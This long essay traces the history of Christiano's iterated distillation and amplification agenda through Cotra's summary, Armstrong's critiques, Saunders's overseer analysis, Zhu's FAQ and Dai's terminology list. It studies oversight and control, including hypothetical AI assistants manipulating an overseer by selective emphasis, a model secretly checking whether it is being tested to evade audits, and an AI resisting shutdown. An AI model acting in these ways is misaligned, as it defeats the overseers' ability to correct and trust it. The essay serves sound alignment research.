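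This makes the two halves of the loop concrete and shows that such a loop can produce superhuman play. Cotra also says the comparison is limited, because tree search is a fixed algorithm, while in IDA a person decides how to use the assistants and may not always do it well. It is also clear why tree search helps, since it looks further ahead.

A commenter in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms that he announced four days after Cotra's post, pointed out another difference. The part of AlphaZero that corresponds to H is the calculation of who has won, which uses the whole board, makes no errors and doesn't rely on the network. H depends on A for advice and may see only what A passes on. The commenter suggested building a version of AlphaZero in which this calculation also depended on the network, to see whether training became unstable. In the toy experiments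 by Christiano and colleagues, H did depend on the model's answers and training still worked, but H was a hand-written algorithm, which can't be flattered or frightened as a person can.

### What has to hold

Cotra calls the scheme a template with "slots" for Amplify and Distill, which rely on abilities that nobody yet has. She lists three properties that seem necessary, though probably not sufficient:

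1. Distill preserves alignment. Given an aligned overseer, narrow training produces a much faster agent that behaves as the overseer would have, with no misaligned optimisation added and nothing important lost from what the overseer values.
2. Amplify preserves alignment. Using an aligned agent many times over does not introduce misaligned optimisation either.
3. Some human experts can keep amplifying without limit. This assumes a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. It also assumes that some people are above that threshold.

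The third condition is close to universality, which readers of the sequence come across in few places besides Cotra's summary. She wrote that Ought was gathering evidence on the second and third conditions.

Cotra separates the cost of running the finished system from the cost of training it. The finished agent is an ordinary learned model with an unusual training history, so it is reasonable to hope that it will cost about as much to run as competing systems. She had not explored what it would take to make training affordable.

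| Part of the agenda | Coverage | What Cotra's summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Weak | The AI should be aligned with the user's interests and H's values; no definition by motive |
| Competitiveness | Good | A clear split between running costs and training costs |
| Training on approval | Weak | One narrow method among several, under another name |
| The loop | Full | Prose, example, pseudocode and analogy |
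| Decomposition and HCH | Weak | Delegation to assistants and the third condition; no HCH |
| Corrigibility | Absent | |
| Informed oversight | Absent | |
| Protection against rare failures | Weak | Training must be "robust", but no method for making it so |
| What is unsolved | Good | Empty slots, unproven conditions and unexplored training costs |

Corrigibility and informed oversight were Christiano's main reasons for thinking that the loop might preserve alignment. Cotra's summary omits them, so it gives the conditions for success but little reason to expect that they will be met. Cotra argues that every copy of A acts as a human assistant would, and that narrow training adds no new behaviour. This is plausible for A[1], but less reassuring several rounds later, when A has to copy a system unlike any human.

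### From guest post to standard name

The day after the summary appeared, habryka (2018), one of LessWrong's developers, linked to it from the site in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. habryka called it "very understandable and quite compelling" and asked Christiano and Cotra for permission to repost it in full. The link drew no comments. habryka's title presented the post as an explanation of the whole agenda, though Cotra had summarized only a proposed training scheme. In an FAQ published that July, Zhu warned against mistaking the training loop for the whole agenda.

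The full text of Cotra's summary appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum almost nine months later, at the end of November, as the first post in the part that the Forum's index calls "the core of the sequence". By then it already had influential readers. Yudkowsky's critique, drafted on 16 March, named it and the older ALBA post as the places where Christiano had described his approach. The DeepMind researcher whose group had at first misunderstood amplification thought Cotra's summary and the October paper were the clearest explanations available, but was still unsure how they fitted into Christiano's agenda. Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, also found the summary easy to understand but limited in scope.

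Cotra introduced the name only as what she would call the scheme "here". Christiano didn't adopt the long form for his sequence or his paper, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, also uses the shorter name. But people kept her abbreviation. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes spoke of "IDA or Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Nguyen's account uses "Iterated Amplification" in its title and "IDA" in its text, which led readers to ask why the abbreviation had a D. Christiano himself has written "iterated amplification (IDA)".

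There is a fair case for keeping the D, since the shorter name drops distillation, the half that makes the scheme competitive. One reader of Nguyen's account had at first taken the proposal to mean that an AI would solve every hard problem by working through a human-approved breakdown of it, which sounded far too slow to compete. Distillation removes this objection because the breaking down happens during training and the finished model answers directly. In the tree of 121 consultations, a system without distillation would need all 121 for each question, while the distilled model would need one call. The same reader saw that this creates a new safety problem, since somebody has to check that the fast model has kept the properties that made the slow system attractive. Another reader thought amplification was the more relevant half, which may be true of the research.

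Even with distillation, IDA's competitiveness is easy to overstate. Cotra hopes that IDA will keep an AI aligned "while achieving state of the art performance at runtime", provided that untrained components, such as search or logic, are also safe. A commenter in the prize thread quoted this to Christiano and objected that some human skills, such as translation, may be lost when split into small pieces, so it seemed that IDA could be aligned or perform at the state of the art, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular training techniques, and that learning from people raised separate problems. He said Cotra's proviso was meant to exclude harmful sources of training data, but agreed that her sentence was slightly misleading if humans were such a source.

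### Ten thousand dollars for a fatal flaw

Christiano's contest offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with entries due by 20 April 2018. He already knew of many possible problems and listed several that might be fatal. Some parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human but impossible to split up. Corrigibility might be incoherent, or too hard to learn, or might not survive amplification. Informed oversight might fail even if amplification worked. The most useful entry would show that every natural fix for a problem also fails. He warned that the contest was not meant to be fair, because he had not explained his ideas clearly and even wrong-headed ideas might be hard to refute.

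Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* on 27 March. He worked mainly from Cotra's summary and used her notation. He had no real objection to the Distill step, and mainly criticized the phrase "preserve alignment".

Armstrong argued that nearly every AI is aligned only within limits. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks given to A[n], and P[n] the set of policies it can choose from. A process could probably ensure that if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on the same tasks using the same policies. But A[n+1] exists to take on the larger T[n+1] using the larger P[n+1], and good behavior on the old tasks with the old policies is little evidence of good behavior on the new ones. A commenter on a later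 post of Armstrong's gave the example of an AI that does not take its energy use into account, starting at 1 watt and using ten times more after each round. Its energy use is no cause for concern in the first several rounds, but after ten it draws 10 gigawatts.

Armstrong's second criticism concerned H, whom he compared to a king with all-seeing ministers. At high levels, H cannot understand the problem without assistants to summarise it and predict the results of each policy. By choosing what to emphasise, they could lead H to any decision without lying. A shared bias would be enough for this, even if they did not conspire, and it could arise by accident. If H runs many copies and stops as soon as one produces a plan he likes, distillation favours whatever gets H's acceptance fastest. Armstrong thought that after a few more rounds the agents would be very good at manipulating H.

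He was less sure of his last point, that solving these problems would make the scheme redundant. He argued that if researchers knew how to turn human preferences into a reward, they could program a friendly AI directly. He acknowledged that a modestly amplified team, perhaps one using A[10], might help them learn how, but said people did not generally present the scheme that way.

The first commenter, known as Wei, regretted that Cotra's article omits corrigibility, which he considered central to how the scheme is supposed to achieve alignment. He added that corrigibility might be just as hard to learn as human values. Armstrong said he had repeatedly failed to make strong corrigibility work, and that it did not address the inconsistency of human values. Christiano replied that he saw many possible concerns with his use of corrigibility, but did not see why inconsistent values in particular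 were a problem, and suspected a miscommunication.

Armstrong and Christiano made more progress in a later discussion, which Armstrong reported in September. Christiano confirmed that by an aligned agent he meant one that takes no unaligned actions and also assesses its successor's decisions in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's own disposition to preserve it. Armstrong accepted that this could pass from one round to the next. But he found it far less intuitive than "a nice agent checks that the next one is nice", and thought it placed heavy demands on A[0] and the people who train it. He expected any such property would probably fail to carry over, already contain everything we value, or be too narrow to be worth having.

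Armstrong was right about Cotra's summary, which never defines alignment. Christiano published his definition, which is based on motive, only in April, after Armstrong had written. Under that definition the spam filter is not a counterexample, because it was never trying to do what anyone wanted and is harmless only because it can do so little. A motive might carry over to new tasks in a way that mere harmlessness does not, but someone has to show that it does, and Christiano's own list of possible fatal flaws includes corrigibility failing to survive amplification. The ministers, however, are a problem for the agenda itself. With them, Armstrong had independently identified the need for informed oversight, which Cotra's summary does not mention.

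The question matters more as the loop repeats. One commenter imagined a 99.9 per cent chance that alignment survives each round. If the rounds are independent, alignment has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Smaller steps make each successor easier to check, but require more rounds. Christiano hopes that corrigible agents will repair small errors, which is a reason to doubt that failures would simply accumulate like this, but a reader who has seen only the loop won't know of it.

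Armstrong did not win. Christiano gave $5,000 to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that limiting what each agent sees may not make the whole system secure. Many simple agents passing messages can carry out any computation, so a malicious input might make the system run an attacker's program. William_S received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that should make people less optimistic. The two largest prizes went to arguments about corrigibility and security amplification, neither of which appears in Cotra's summary.

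### Recipe or framework

Late in 2018, when a commenter asked how DeepMind's recursive reward modelling related to his work, Christiano called iterated amplification "a very general framework" that combines any procedure for making an agent more capable with any procedure for using a strong expert to train an efficient agent. Each procedure's output becomes the other's input. Splitting up tasks is the main candidate for the first procedure, but there are many alternatives. The framework doesn't even require a human, and Christiano thought it fairly likely that people would instead start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning.

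Christiano's conditions also differ from Cotra's. The property the loop preserves may be alignment, corrigibility, or something similar. Distillation preserves it only if the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent being trained, and amplification has to produce such experts. This requirement, which Cotra does not include, is the part that involves oversight. Christiano valued the framework because it divides one hard problem into two that look easier, although he expected one of them to contain almost all the difficulty.

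Cotra also treated iterated amplification as a framework rather than a fixed procedure, describing it as a "template" with "slots". But the pseudocode and the example of an assistant ordering lunch are easier to remember than the caveat about slots. LessWrong's short definition of iterated amplification describes only the training loop.

One commenter on Cotra's post considered the scheme safe if each A imitates the amplified system but unsafe if A instead maximises a reward that the system gives out, and asked for separate names for the two designs. In the imitation design, if A[0] is a rock and H always uses two copies of A, A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. Another commenter had noticed two overseers in the literature, a passive one that A copies and an active one that rates what A does. Both designs fit Cotra's pseudocode, but a safety argument for one gives little support for the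 safety of the other.

Christiano's own usage has also varied. In 2018 he said recursive reward modelling fitted the framework. Later, answering a reader's question in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, he described recursive reward modelling as a different approach that avoids IDA's limits because it lets the overseer judge actions by their results. He also called IDA "a plausible algorithm" there, but said he had presented it as a research direction because it was not yet fleshed out.

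## Documents that corrected misreadings of the loop

A reader of Cotra's summary could picture the loop clearly and still misunderstand what the person in it does or why the result should be safe. People who had been confused themselves did much of the correcting. William Saunders wrote about the person's role in April 2018, Alex Zhu wrote about the safety argument that July, and Wei Dai went through the vocabulary in 2019.

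### How much the overseer may read

Saunders, posting as William_S, won $2,000 in Christiano's contest. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano classed his entry as a clarification of the scheme, not a new objection to it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes two different overseers that a reader could infer from Christiano's posts. Saunders said he had only recently noticed the difference himself.

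A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. They read as much of the task as they can in that time, delegate parts and look at the results. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. Cotra's example of an office assistant suggests this kind of overseer. The main doubt is whether people can divide up the work, for example whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if no member knew the subject and each had 15 minutes with the book.

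A low-bandwidth overseer may respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this includes the original question and every answer to a subquestion. The overseer can forward longer material to other copies, but only without looking at it. Saunders reported Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, and estimated how much an overseer could see at once with sets of those sizes.

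| Kind of input | With 10⁸ inputs | With 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Words in any combination, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

The first entry follows from 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸. Seven words give 10²⁸ phrases, and an eighth would exceed 10³⁰. Ordinary English allows more words because most combinations never occur. The figure of 10 words assumes each word is about as hard to guess as the roll of a die, since 6¹⁰ is about 60 million.

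With so few possible inputs, someone could in principle record the person's response to each one and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Saunders reasoned that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

### Why the questions have to be small

Saunders took the low-bandwidth picture from Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification*. Christiano worried about attacks, meaning messages that make an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that might persuade a copy of him to sabotage the group. Attacks differ from lapses that happen by chance. If he had a destructive urge on one day in a million, a large group of copies would rarely include more than one such member, and the rest could contain the damage. Christiano calls this reliability amplification. But if ten copies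 read the same persuasive argument, all ten will behave badly. Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

His plan was to split questions until the pieces were too simple to contain an attack. He defined the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that he would choose Q if he picked a question at random, so rarer questions are more complex. Let k₀ be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split further, and kₐ that of the simplest attack on one person. If kₐ is greater than k₀, the group can break up any question complex enough to be dangerous before anyone reads it whole. Building groups out of such groups should then keep raising the complexity of the simplest successful attack.

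This works only if splitting really makes questions simpler. One way to choose a random question is to take another random question and pick one of its subquestions, and Christiano supposed that he would do this half the time. "When did this happen?" can arise from asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or from asking whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If every question has N subquestions, then

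µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers all the questions Qᵢ that can lead to the subquestion Q′. So Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question has at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the possible sources. With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, which means that the subquestion must lose about 5 bits of information about its origin. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected that researchers could find a better one.

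The figure of 10⁸ is based on how many questions people could test. By Christiano's estimate, a person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a small team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. Christiano was counting questions that people might plausibly ask, so the safe set could include a long but commonplace question and exclude five random letters. Saunders's conversion into ordinary English is the closest to Christiano's meaning.

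### Explicit reasoning in place of human judgement

A high-bandwidth overseer brings common sense to each task, which is a good reason to expect a system built from such overseers to consider problems as people do and produce solutions people can understand. A low-bandwidth overseer sees too little of each task to use much common sense. Saunders concluded that "learns to reason from humans" no longer accurately describes the low-bandwidth version, because people first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in tiny steps, which the AI then learns.

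Much of the difficulty therefore comes before training, when someone has to divide tasks into small pieces that are safe in combination. Suppose the question "What action does the user want me to take?" is split into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both subquestions look harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for an approximate model of the user, and that model could be wrong. Christiano used much the same example to show that cooperative individuals can form an uncooperative group. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably avoid such mistakes, but he mainly counted on progress in understanding what causes them.

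Explicit reasoning can go surprisingly far. Christiano had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows and the judge may see only a single pixel. One debater says the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to that pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same chain in reverse to classify the picture. A commenter on Saunders's post doubted this would work for photographs of two people who look alike, because we can reliably tell such people apart without being able to say how.

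Christiano accepted that some abilities would disappear. After enough rounds, a system that had started with a French speaker might know no French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He hoped it could recover what it had lost by learning to use outside sources well, including human experts. He left open whether such a limited overseer could still reach arbitrary levels of intelligence when combined with enough copies of itself.

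Another commenter objected that a person who solves a mathematical problem in explicit steps is not reasoning less like a human. The reply was that this scheme requires explicit steps even where intuition works better, and that the steps are so small that calling them inhuman helps readers stop imagining a very large committee.

Saunders also warned against counting evidence twice. A reader may find the high-bandwidth version plausible because it is easy to understand and avoids some hard philosophical problems, then grow more confident because Christiano is optimistic. But Christiano's optimism applied to a different design, since he thought the low-bandwidth version was more likely to work. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he realized this, though he still saw uses for high-bandwidth oversight, such as a fallback for limited tasks over a limited time. A commenter in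 the prize thread thought the high-bandwidth version was dangerous because it looks safe enough that a government under military or economic pressure might deploy it without solving the problem of attacks.

Several commenters discussed having a high-bandwidth system design the low-bandwidth overseer, which would expose the high-bandwidth system to fewer inputs than if it ran everything. One pointed out that an attack on the high-bandwidth system might survive inside the design and then corrupt the people who checked the design. Another answered that a tree of 10²⁰ consultations might almost certainly encounter an attack where a tree of 10¹⁵ would not, and that the smaller tree might be enough.

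A commenter soon used the distinction to correct Eric Langlois, another prizewinner, who had assumed that the first trained model must already contain H's values, at least implicitly. The commenter sent him to Saunders's post. With low-bandwidth oversight, the first model cannot learn those values. It is supposed to learn corrigibility, and only much later models can learn what a user cares about. Langlois asked why developers could not train corrigibility directly into a powerful agent instead. The answer was that they could skip amplification if they could do this without a stronger overseer. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, called Saunders's post excellent and said that it had improved his understanding of the agenda, which he rarely said of anything that Christiano had not written.

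### The half of the scheme that keeps it safe

Zhu had been very confused about the agenda, had talked to others with the same trouble, and had checked his understanding with Christiano many times. His *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, published on 1 July 2018, describes a common misconception that the loop, with imitation as its only form of training, is the whole agenda. Zhu considered this a fair account of how the system becomes more capable, but it leaves out inspecting the model's cognition and amplifying its robustness, which are supposed to keep the system aligned. A reader could easily get this misconception from Cotra's summary, which Zhu still recommended as an introduction.

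According to one question in the FAQ, imitation loses small details, and 100 rounds of it would leave a system only loosely aligned. Zhu agreed, but wrote that imitation mainly gets each new model started. Most of the assurance, he wrote, comes from later reinforcement learning, in which the amplified system helps set the reward while the model works on a wide range of tasks and answers questions about its own thinking. Red teams also invent situations that might lead the model to act subversively.

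The reward is approval, which Zhu compared to the rating from 1 to 5 we would give an action if we saw it. He argued that using approval avoids having to teach an AI all of human values, because even a crude understanding of people is enough to predict they would strongly disapprove of an assistant that killed or manipulated them.

### The audit

One worry is that the model learns to look good. Zhu answers that the overseer also trains it to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for. Thorough examinations take too much effort to do every time, so the overseer occasionally picks an explanation at random and examines it closely, like an auditor going through a company's accounts. If the overseer finds anything subversive, it penalizes the model severely.

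A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let a be the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects cheating, g the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss from being caught. Cheating does not pay if

a × d × L > (1 − a × d) × g.

If one action in 100 is audited and the audit never misses, the loss has to be more than 99 times the gain. If the audit misses half of all cheating, the loss has to be more than 199 times the gain. But if the audit cannot recognise some kind of cheating, no penalty is large enough to deter it, even though the penalty is the part of Zhu's argument that people are likely to remember. Zhu acknowledged that the overseer's ability to evaluate explanations is critical, and that nothing guarantees that an explanation matches what the model actually did. He thought only that honesty was probably the easiest way for a well-audited model to earn its reward.

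He also had reason to expect capable auditors. Distillation loses some of the capability that amplification adds, so the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified system that audits it. The idealised arithmetic of 4, 13, 40 and 121 consultations assumes that each new model matches its trainer exactly, so an auditor's only advantage would be the freedom to spend longer on a single decision.

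Later research suggests how much the gap matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, and includes iterated amplification among the techniques meant to control very capable AI. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52 per cent of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and less often when the gap is larger. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, a 400-point advantage means scoring about 10 points out of every 11. These figures do not refute Zhu, because he was comparing each model with its immediate auditor. But the loop is meant to end with a system far more than 400 points stronger than the person who starts it.

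One commenter on the FAQ asked how anyone could check an explanation of something they could not understand without it. Another imagined a model that spends 99 per cent of its thinking on being helpful and 1 per cent, well hidden, on working out whether it is still being tested. Christiano replied that the overseer mostly evaluates actions and tries out hypothetical situations, and looks inside the model only as an aid. Explanations therefore play a smaller role in his reply than in Zhu's answers.

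For the hidden 1 per cent, Christiano relied on giving the tester advantages that ordinary use doesn't provide. A tester might set the model's internal activations directly, which no real input could do, or might only have to find a case where the model's reasoning is even remotely suspicious. The method succeeds if a dangerous input is much more likely to turn up in testing than after deployment.

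Zhu conceded that an audit would miss an assistant that talks its operator into an extreme position while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. He thought this failure could be severe, but noted that a very clever human assistant could do the same and that Christiano was not trying to prevent it.

### Voting against errors

Zhu named reliability amplification and security amplification as the two approaches Christiano considered important for keeping a group of aligned agents aligned. The tree of 121 consultations illustrates the need for reliability amplification. If each consultation has a 1 per cent chance of error, the tree gives a sound answer only about 30 per cent of the time.

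Now suppose that three copies answer each question and the majority wins. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all 121 votes go right is therefore 0.9997¹²¹, or about 96 per cent, for three times as many consultations.

This assumes that the copies err independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model reading the same words. A misleading passage, a gap in the training data or a deliberate attack can make all three fail at once, and security amplification has to deal with these shared errors. If a tenth of the errors are shared, so that all three copies fail together on one question in 1,000, the chance of a sound answer drops from 96 to about 86 per cent. If half are shared, it drops to about 54 per cent, and if all are, it is 30 per cent, the same as without voting.

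Voting is also harder when a question has many good answers. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent picking at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree, a vote cannot single out the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1 per cent. He proposed that three agents talk for a while, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they find acceptable. The discussion leaves them less time to think about the action, and a bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could dominate it. Reliability amplification therefore gives up some capability, which Christiano hoped ordinary amplification would more than restore.

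### Corrigibility as caution

A helper asked to oversee something may delegate the job to another helper, who delegates it again. After a hundred such steps, the last helper may have a badly distorted idea of what the first person wanted. Zhu accepted this, and said that the loop should therefore preserve something closer to alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned enough and cautious enough, rather than alignment alone. The FAQ calls this corrigibility. When a corrigible model is unsure whether its overseer would approve, it asks, and the assistants who make up most of the overseer either answer with confidence or pass the question up to the person.

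The next question in the FAQ is whether corrigibility might become distorted too. Zhu answered with Christiano's intuitions that corrigibility repairs itself and has a simple core that people can teach to an AI. To make self-repair plausible, Zhu described people who care deeply about the truth, know they have blind spots and look for ways to remove them. Their beliefs tend to improve over time, and so does their skill at improving them. A corrigible assistant would have the same attitude towards being helpful.

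Zhu did not claim that this analogy settled the matter. He reported that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility turned out to be hard to learn safely or not self-correcting. The intuition also depends on reliable evaluation. A well-meaning overseer will approve a subversive model if it can't detect the subversion, and an agent does not stay corrigible once an attack has corrupted its reasoning.

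In the comments, Christiano clarified that his approach depended on whether agents could combine without creating new incorrigible behaviour, and on how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs. He read much of Yudkowsky's criticism as assuming that he relied on a model that is corrigible in one situation staying corrigible in a new one by itself, which he did not.

### What sits inside the boxes

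Zhu called Christiano's original version, in which the copies only ask and answer questions, weak HCH. In strong HCH, the copies can also talk to one another directly and read and write in a shared external memory, so they can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. By mid-2018 Christiano meant the strong version whenever he wrote "HCH", but most readers still took it to mean the weak one.

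The shared memory matters for tasks that need accumulated knowledge. If a person who doesn't know calculus has to design a rocket, a tree of copies of that person, each starting from nothing, will struggle. With a shared memory, the copies can build up knowledge that no single one of them holds. Zhu compared them to ants in a colony, but said he was unsure how the details would work.

Both versions require that any large insight can be built from enough small ones. Zhu defended this with a chain of estimates. Someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could perhaps prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to match one year of that person's progress, and the same holds for the steps down to 140 and 120, then someone with an IQ of 120 needs 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years. Each factor of 100 assumes that the slower thinker can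 eventually make the same progress, which a sceptic about universality would deny.

Zhu then corrected two parts of the usual image of HCH. He wrote that readers should picture a corrigible question-answering assistant in each box, not a human, and that no model thinks like an HCH at any point in training. Distillation produces ordinary learned agents, and only the amplified system, which divides tasks among copies, comes close to the picture. Zhu wrote that he was still confused about what it means for an HCH to approve of a model's thinking. One commenter, who had thought HCH was amplification with human assistants, was left unsure how the two differed.

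### Christiano's endorsement

According to a note in the published FAQ, Christiano asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. The note adds that Christiano had no major disagreement with what remained, though he might have put many small points differently.

Yudkowsky wanted to know how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ before putting much effort into arguing against it. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI had published on 19 May, he had already struggled to work out exactly what the scheme was. He sketched where he thought they disagreed, but expected Christiano to reply, "No, no, the idea is something else". Another commenter pointed him to the note. It helped less than one might hope, because Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had still not engaged with his basic hope, which was to train models that leave a wide margin around any irreversible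 mistake. A reader of the exchange thought that most of the progress had come from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations one by one.

The FAQ ends with the four open problems that Christiano considered most important:

- **Worst-case guarantees.** Oversight has to be reliable enough to prevent a subversive agent from emerging during distillation.
- **Transparent cognition.** People need to extract the concepts, facts and regularities that a trained model has learned.
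- **Formalising corrigibility.** A formal definition might make it possible to prove that systems above some low threshold become corrigible and stay so.
- **Aligned capability amplification.** People have to divide up every task that matters without, in effect, building an aligned AI by hand out of human transistors.

The first of these does not require an overseer that never fails. Christiano explained in the comments that the overseer repeatedly tests a model for inputs that would make it behave badly. If the overseer fails 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the tests fail, which is very different from the model being dangerous on 10 per cent of its inputs. A commenter asked what happens after deployment, when situations change and human feedback is slow compared with the AI. Christiano was fairly optimistic that the simplest questions would stay manageable. He was not sure any formal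 guarantee was possible if people could neither break questions down that far nor remove the human from the process.

Zhu judged the agenda "not very close" to completion. People often mistook Christiano's optimism about an approach for a belief that he already had a solution.

| Part of the agenda | Coverage | What Zhu's FAQ contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Full | Assistants that only try to help, with a list of problems they are not meant to solve |
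| Competitiveness | Good | The aim and the reason for it, an AI arms race, but little about costs |
| Training on approval | Full | Ratings of single actions, and why approval is easier to learn than values |
| The loop | Good | A correction of the usual picture; readers need to know the basic steps already |
| Decomposition and HCH | Full | Weak and strong HCH, worked examples, and translation as an unresolved case |
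| Corrigibility | Full | Caution, the two intuitions and what depends on them |
| Informed oversight | Full | The audit, and the conditions it needs |
| Protection against rare failures | Good | Red teams and both kinds of amplification, without much on how they work |
| What is unsolved | Full | Four open problems, in Christiano's order |

The FAQ complements Cotra's summary well because it is strongest on corrigibility and oversight, the topics the summary covers least well. One commenter thought that "substantially assist" understated the competitiveness goal. As he understood it, Christiano wanted aligned systems to be at least 90 per cent as efficient as unaligned ones at any objective.

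### Eleven confusions about words

By October 2019, Dai had been discussing the agenda with Christiano for years and was losing track of what they had settled. When he read one of Christiano's clarifications, he strongly felt that Christiano had told him the same thing before, but he could not remember when. In *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, Dai (2019) collected the misunderstandings he believed he and others had cleared up, and linked most of them to the original discussion. He warned that he might still be confused about some of them without realising it.

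| Term | Mistaken reading | Dai's clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The broader safety problem that other people meant by the word | Christiano means intent alignment, though he sometimes shortens it |
| Short-term and narrow preferences | The same thing | Christiano once used the terms interchangeably but no longer does |
| Preferences | What people choose or say they want now | What they would want after long thought with good help |
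| Corrigibility | Acting on someone's short-term preferences | Roughly, letting that person modify the agent; acting on short-term preferences is one way to achieve it |
| Act-based agent | An AI that tries to act as a human would | For most people now, an AI that serves short-term preferences-on-reflection |
| Act-based corrigibility | A single idea | Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, used it both for a method and for the kind of corrigibility the method produces |
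| Learning that the user wants corrigibility | Enough to make the AI corrigible | Not enough, since the AI may misjudge what the user would want on reflection |
| Distillation | Supervised learning | Usually reinforcement learning |
| Outer alignment | Not a problem for IDA | A real problem when distillation uses reinforcement learning, and one that earlier writing had neglected |
| Corrigible to the user | The user controls the AI | The AI serves a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and government agencies |
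| Strategy-stealing | Watching and copying a rival's strategy | A term from game theory for finding strategies that gain as much influence as a rival's |

The entries on preferences affect the safety argument as well as the wording, because Christiano's argument about the off switch depends on what the overseer prefers. If "preferences" means what the overseer would want after long reflection, an AI could wrongly conclude that such an overseer would rather leave it running. It might then resist the switch even though it knows what the overseer wants now. Zhu's rating from 1 to 5, which we would give on just seeing an action, suggests the everyday meaning of approval and does not show this problem.

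A commenter used AlphaZero to explain "short-term preferences-on-reflection". In this example, AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game, its short-term preference is the move its network immediately suggests, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous search. Another reader found it odd that the ideal was called by the ordinary word "preferences", while what developers might easily train on by accident had the clumsier name "preferences-as-elicited".

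The entries on distillation and outer alignment belong together, because a model that maximises a reward can exploit any gap between the reward and what people want. Confusion about both topics was not fully resolved. One reader pointed out that the FAQ describes distillation as a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, and asked whether Christiano had since dropped the imitation. Another could not see what outer alignment problem would arise with supervised learning, which Dai had mentioned as a possibility.

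The entry on whom the AI obeys corrects the FAQ and Cotra equally. Zhu wrote of assistants that only try to help their operators, and readers would naturally take "operator" to mean the person using the system. Dai thought the phrase "corrigible to the user" was very misleading, because a commercial system would probably ignore a user who wanted to change most aspects of how it works.

One reader described a confusion of his own that is relevant to Cotra's first round: he had thought the first distilled model would be basically human-level, and now understood that it would be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others. Another reader still did not know why the scheme should avoid catastrophe. The explanations this reader considered were that it starts from human imitation or approval, that corrigibility repairs itself, or that somebody will invent a way to rule out rare failures.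 This reader understood Christiano's answer in the exchange with Yudkowsky to be the last of these. Zhu's FAQ puts ruling out rare failures first among the problems still to be solved.

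## Two long accounts by outsiders in 2020

By the end of 2019 a newcomer could read Christiano's sequence, Cotra's short summary, Zhu's FAQ and Dai's list of confusing words, but none of them explained the whole agenda from the beginning to somebody outside the field. Two outsiders, Chi Nguyen and Rafael Harth, published longer explanations in 2020. Nguyen came to the subject with no technical background. Harth, the LessWrong reader who questioned the sequence's choice of opening post, had found every existing explanation of the scheme confusing. LessWrong's tag page for iterated amplification lists reading times of 39 minutes for Nguyen's account and 15 for Harth's.

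### Four weeks of study

Nguyen wrote *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute. It took about four weeks, and Nguyen had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety. Nguyen planned to revise the text but never did, so it was published as it was in August 2020 and includes nothing from after September 2019.

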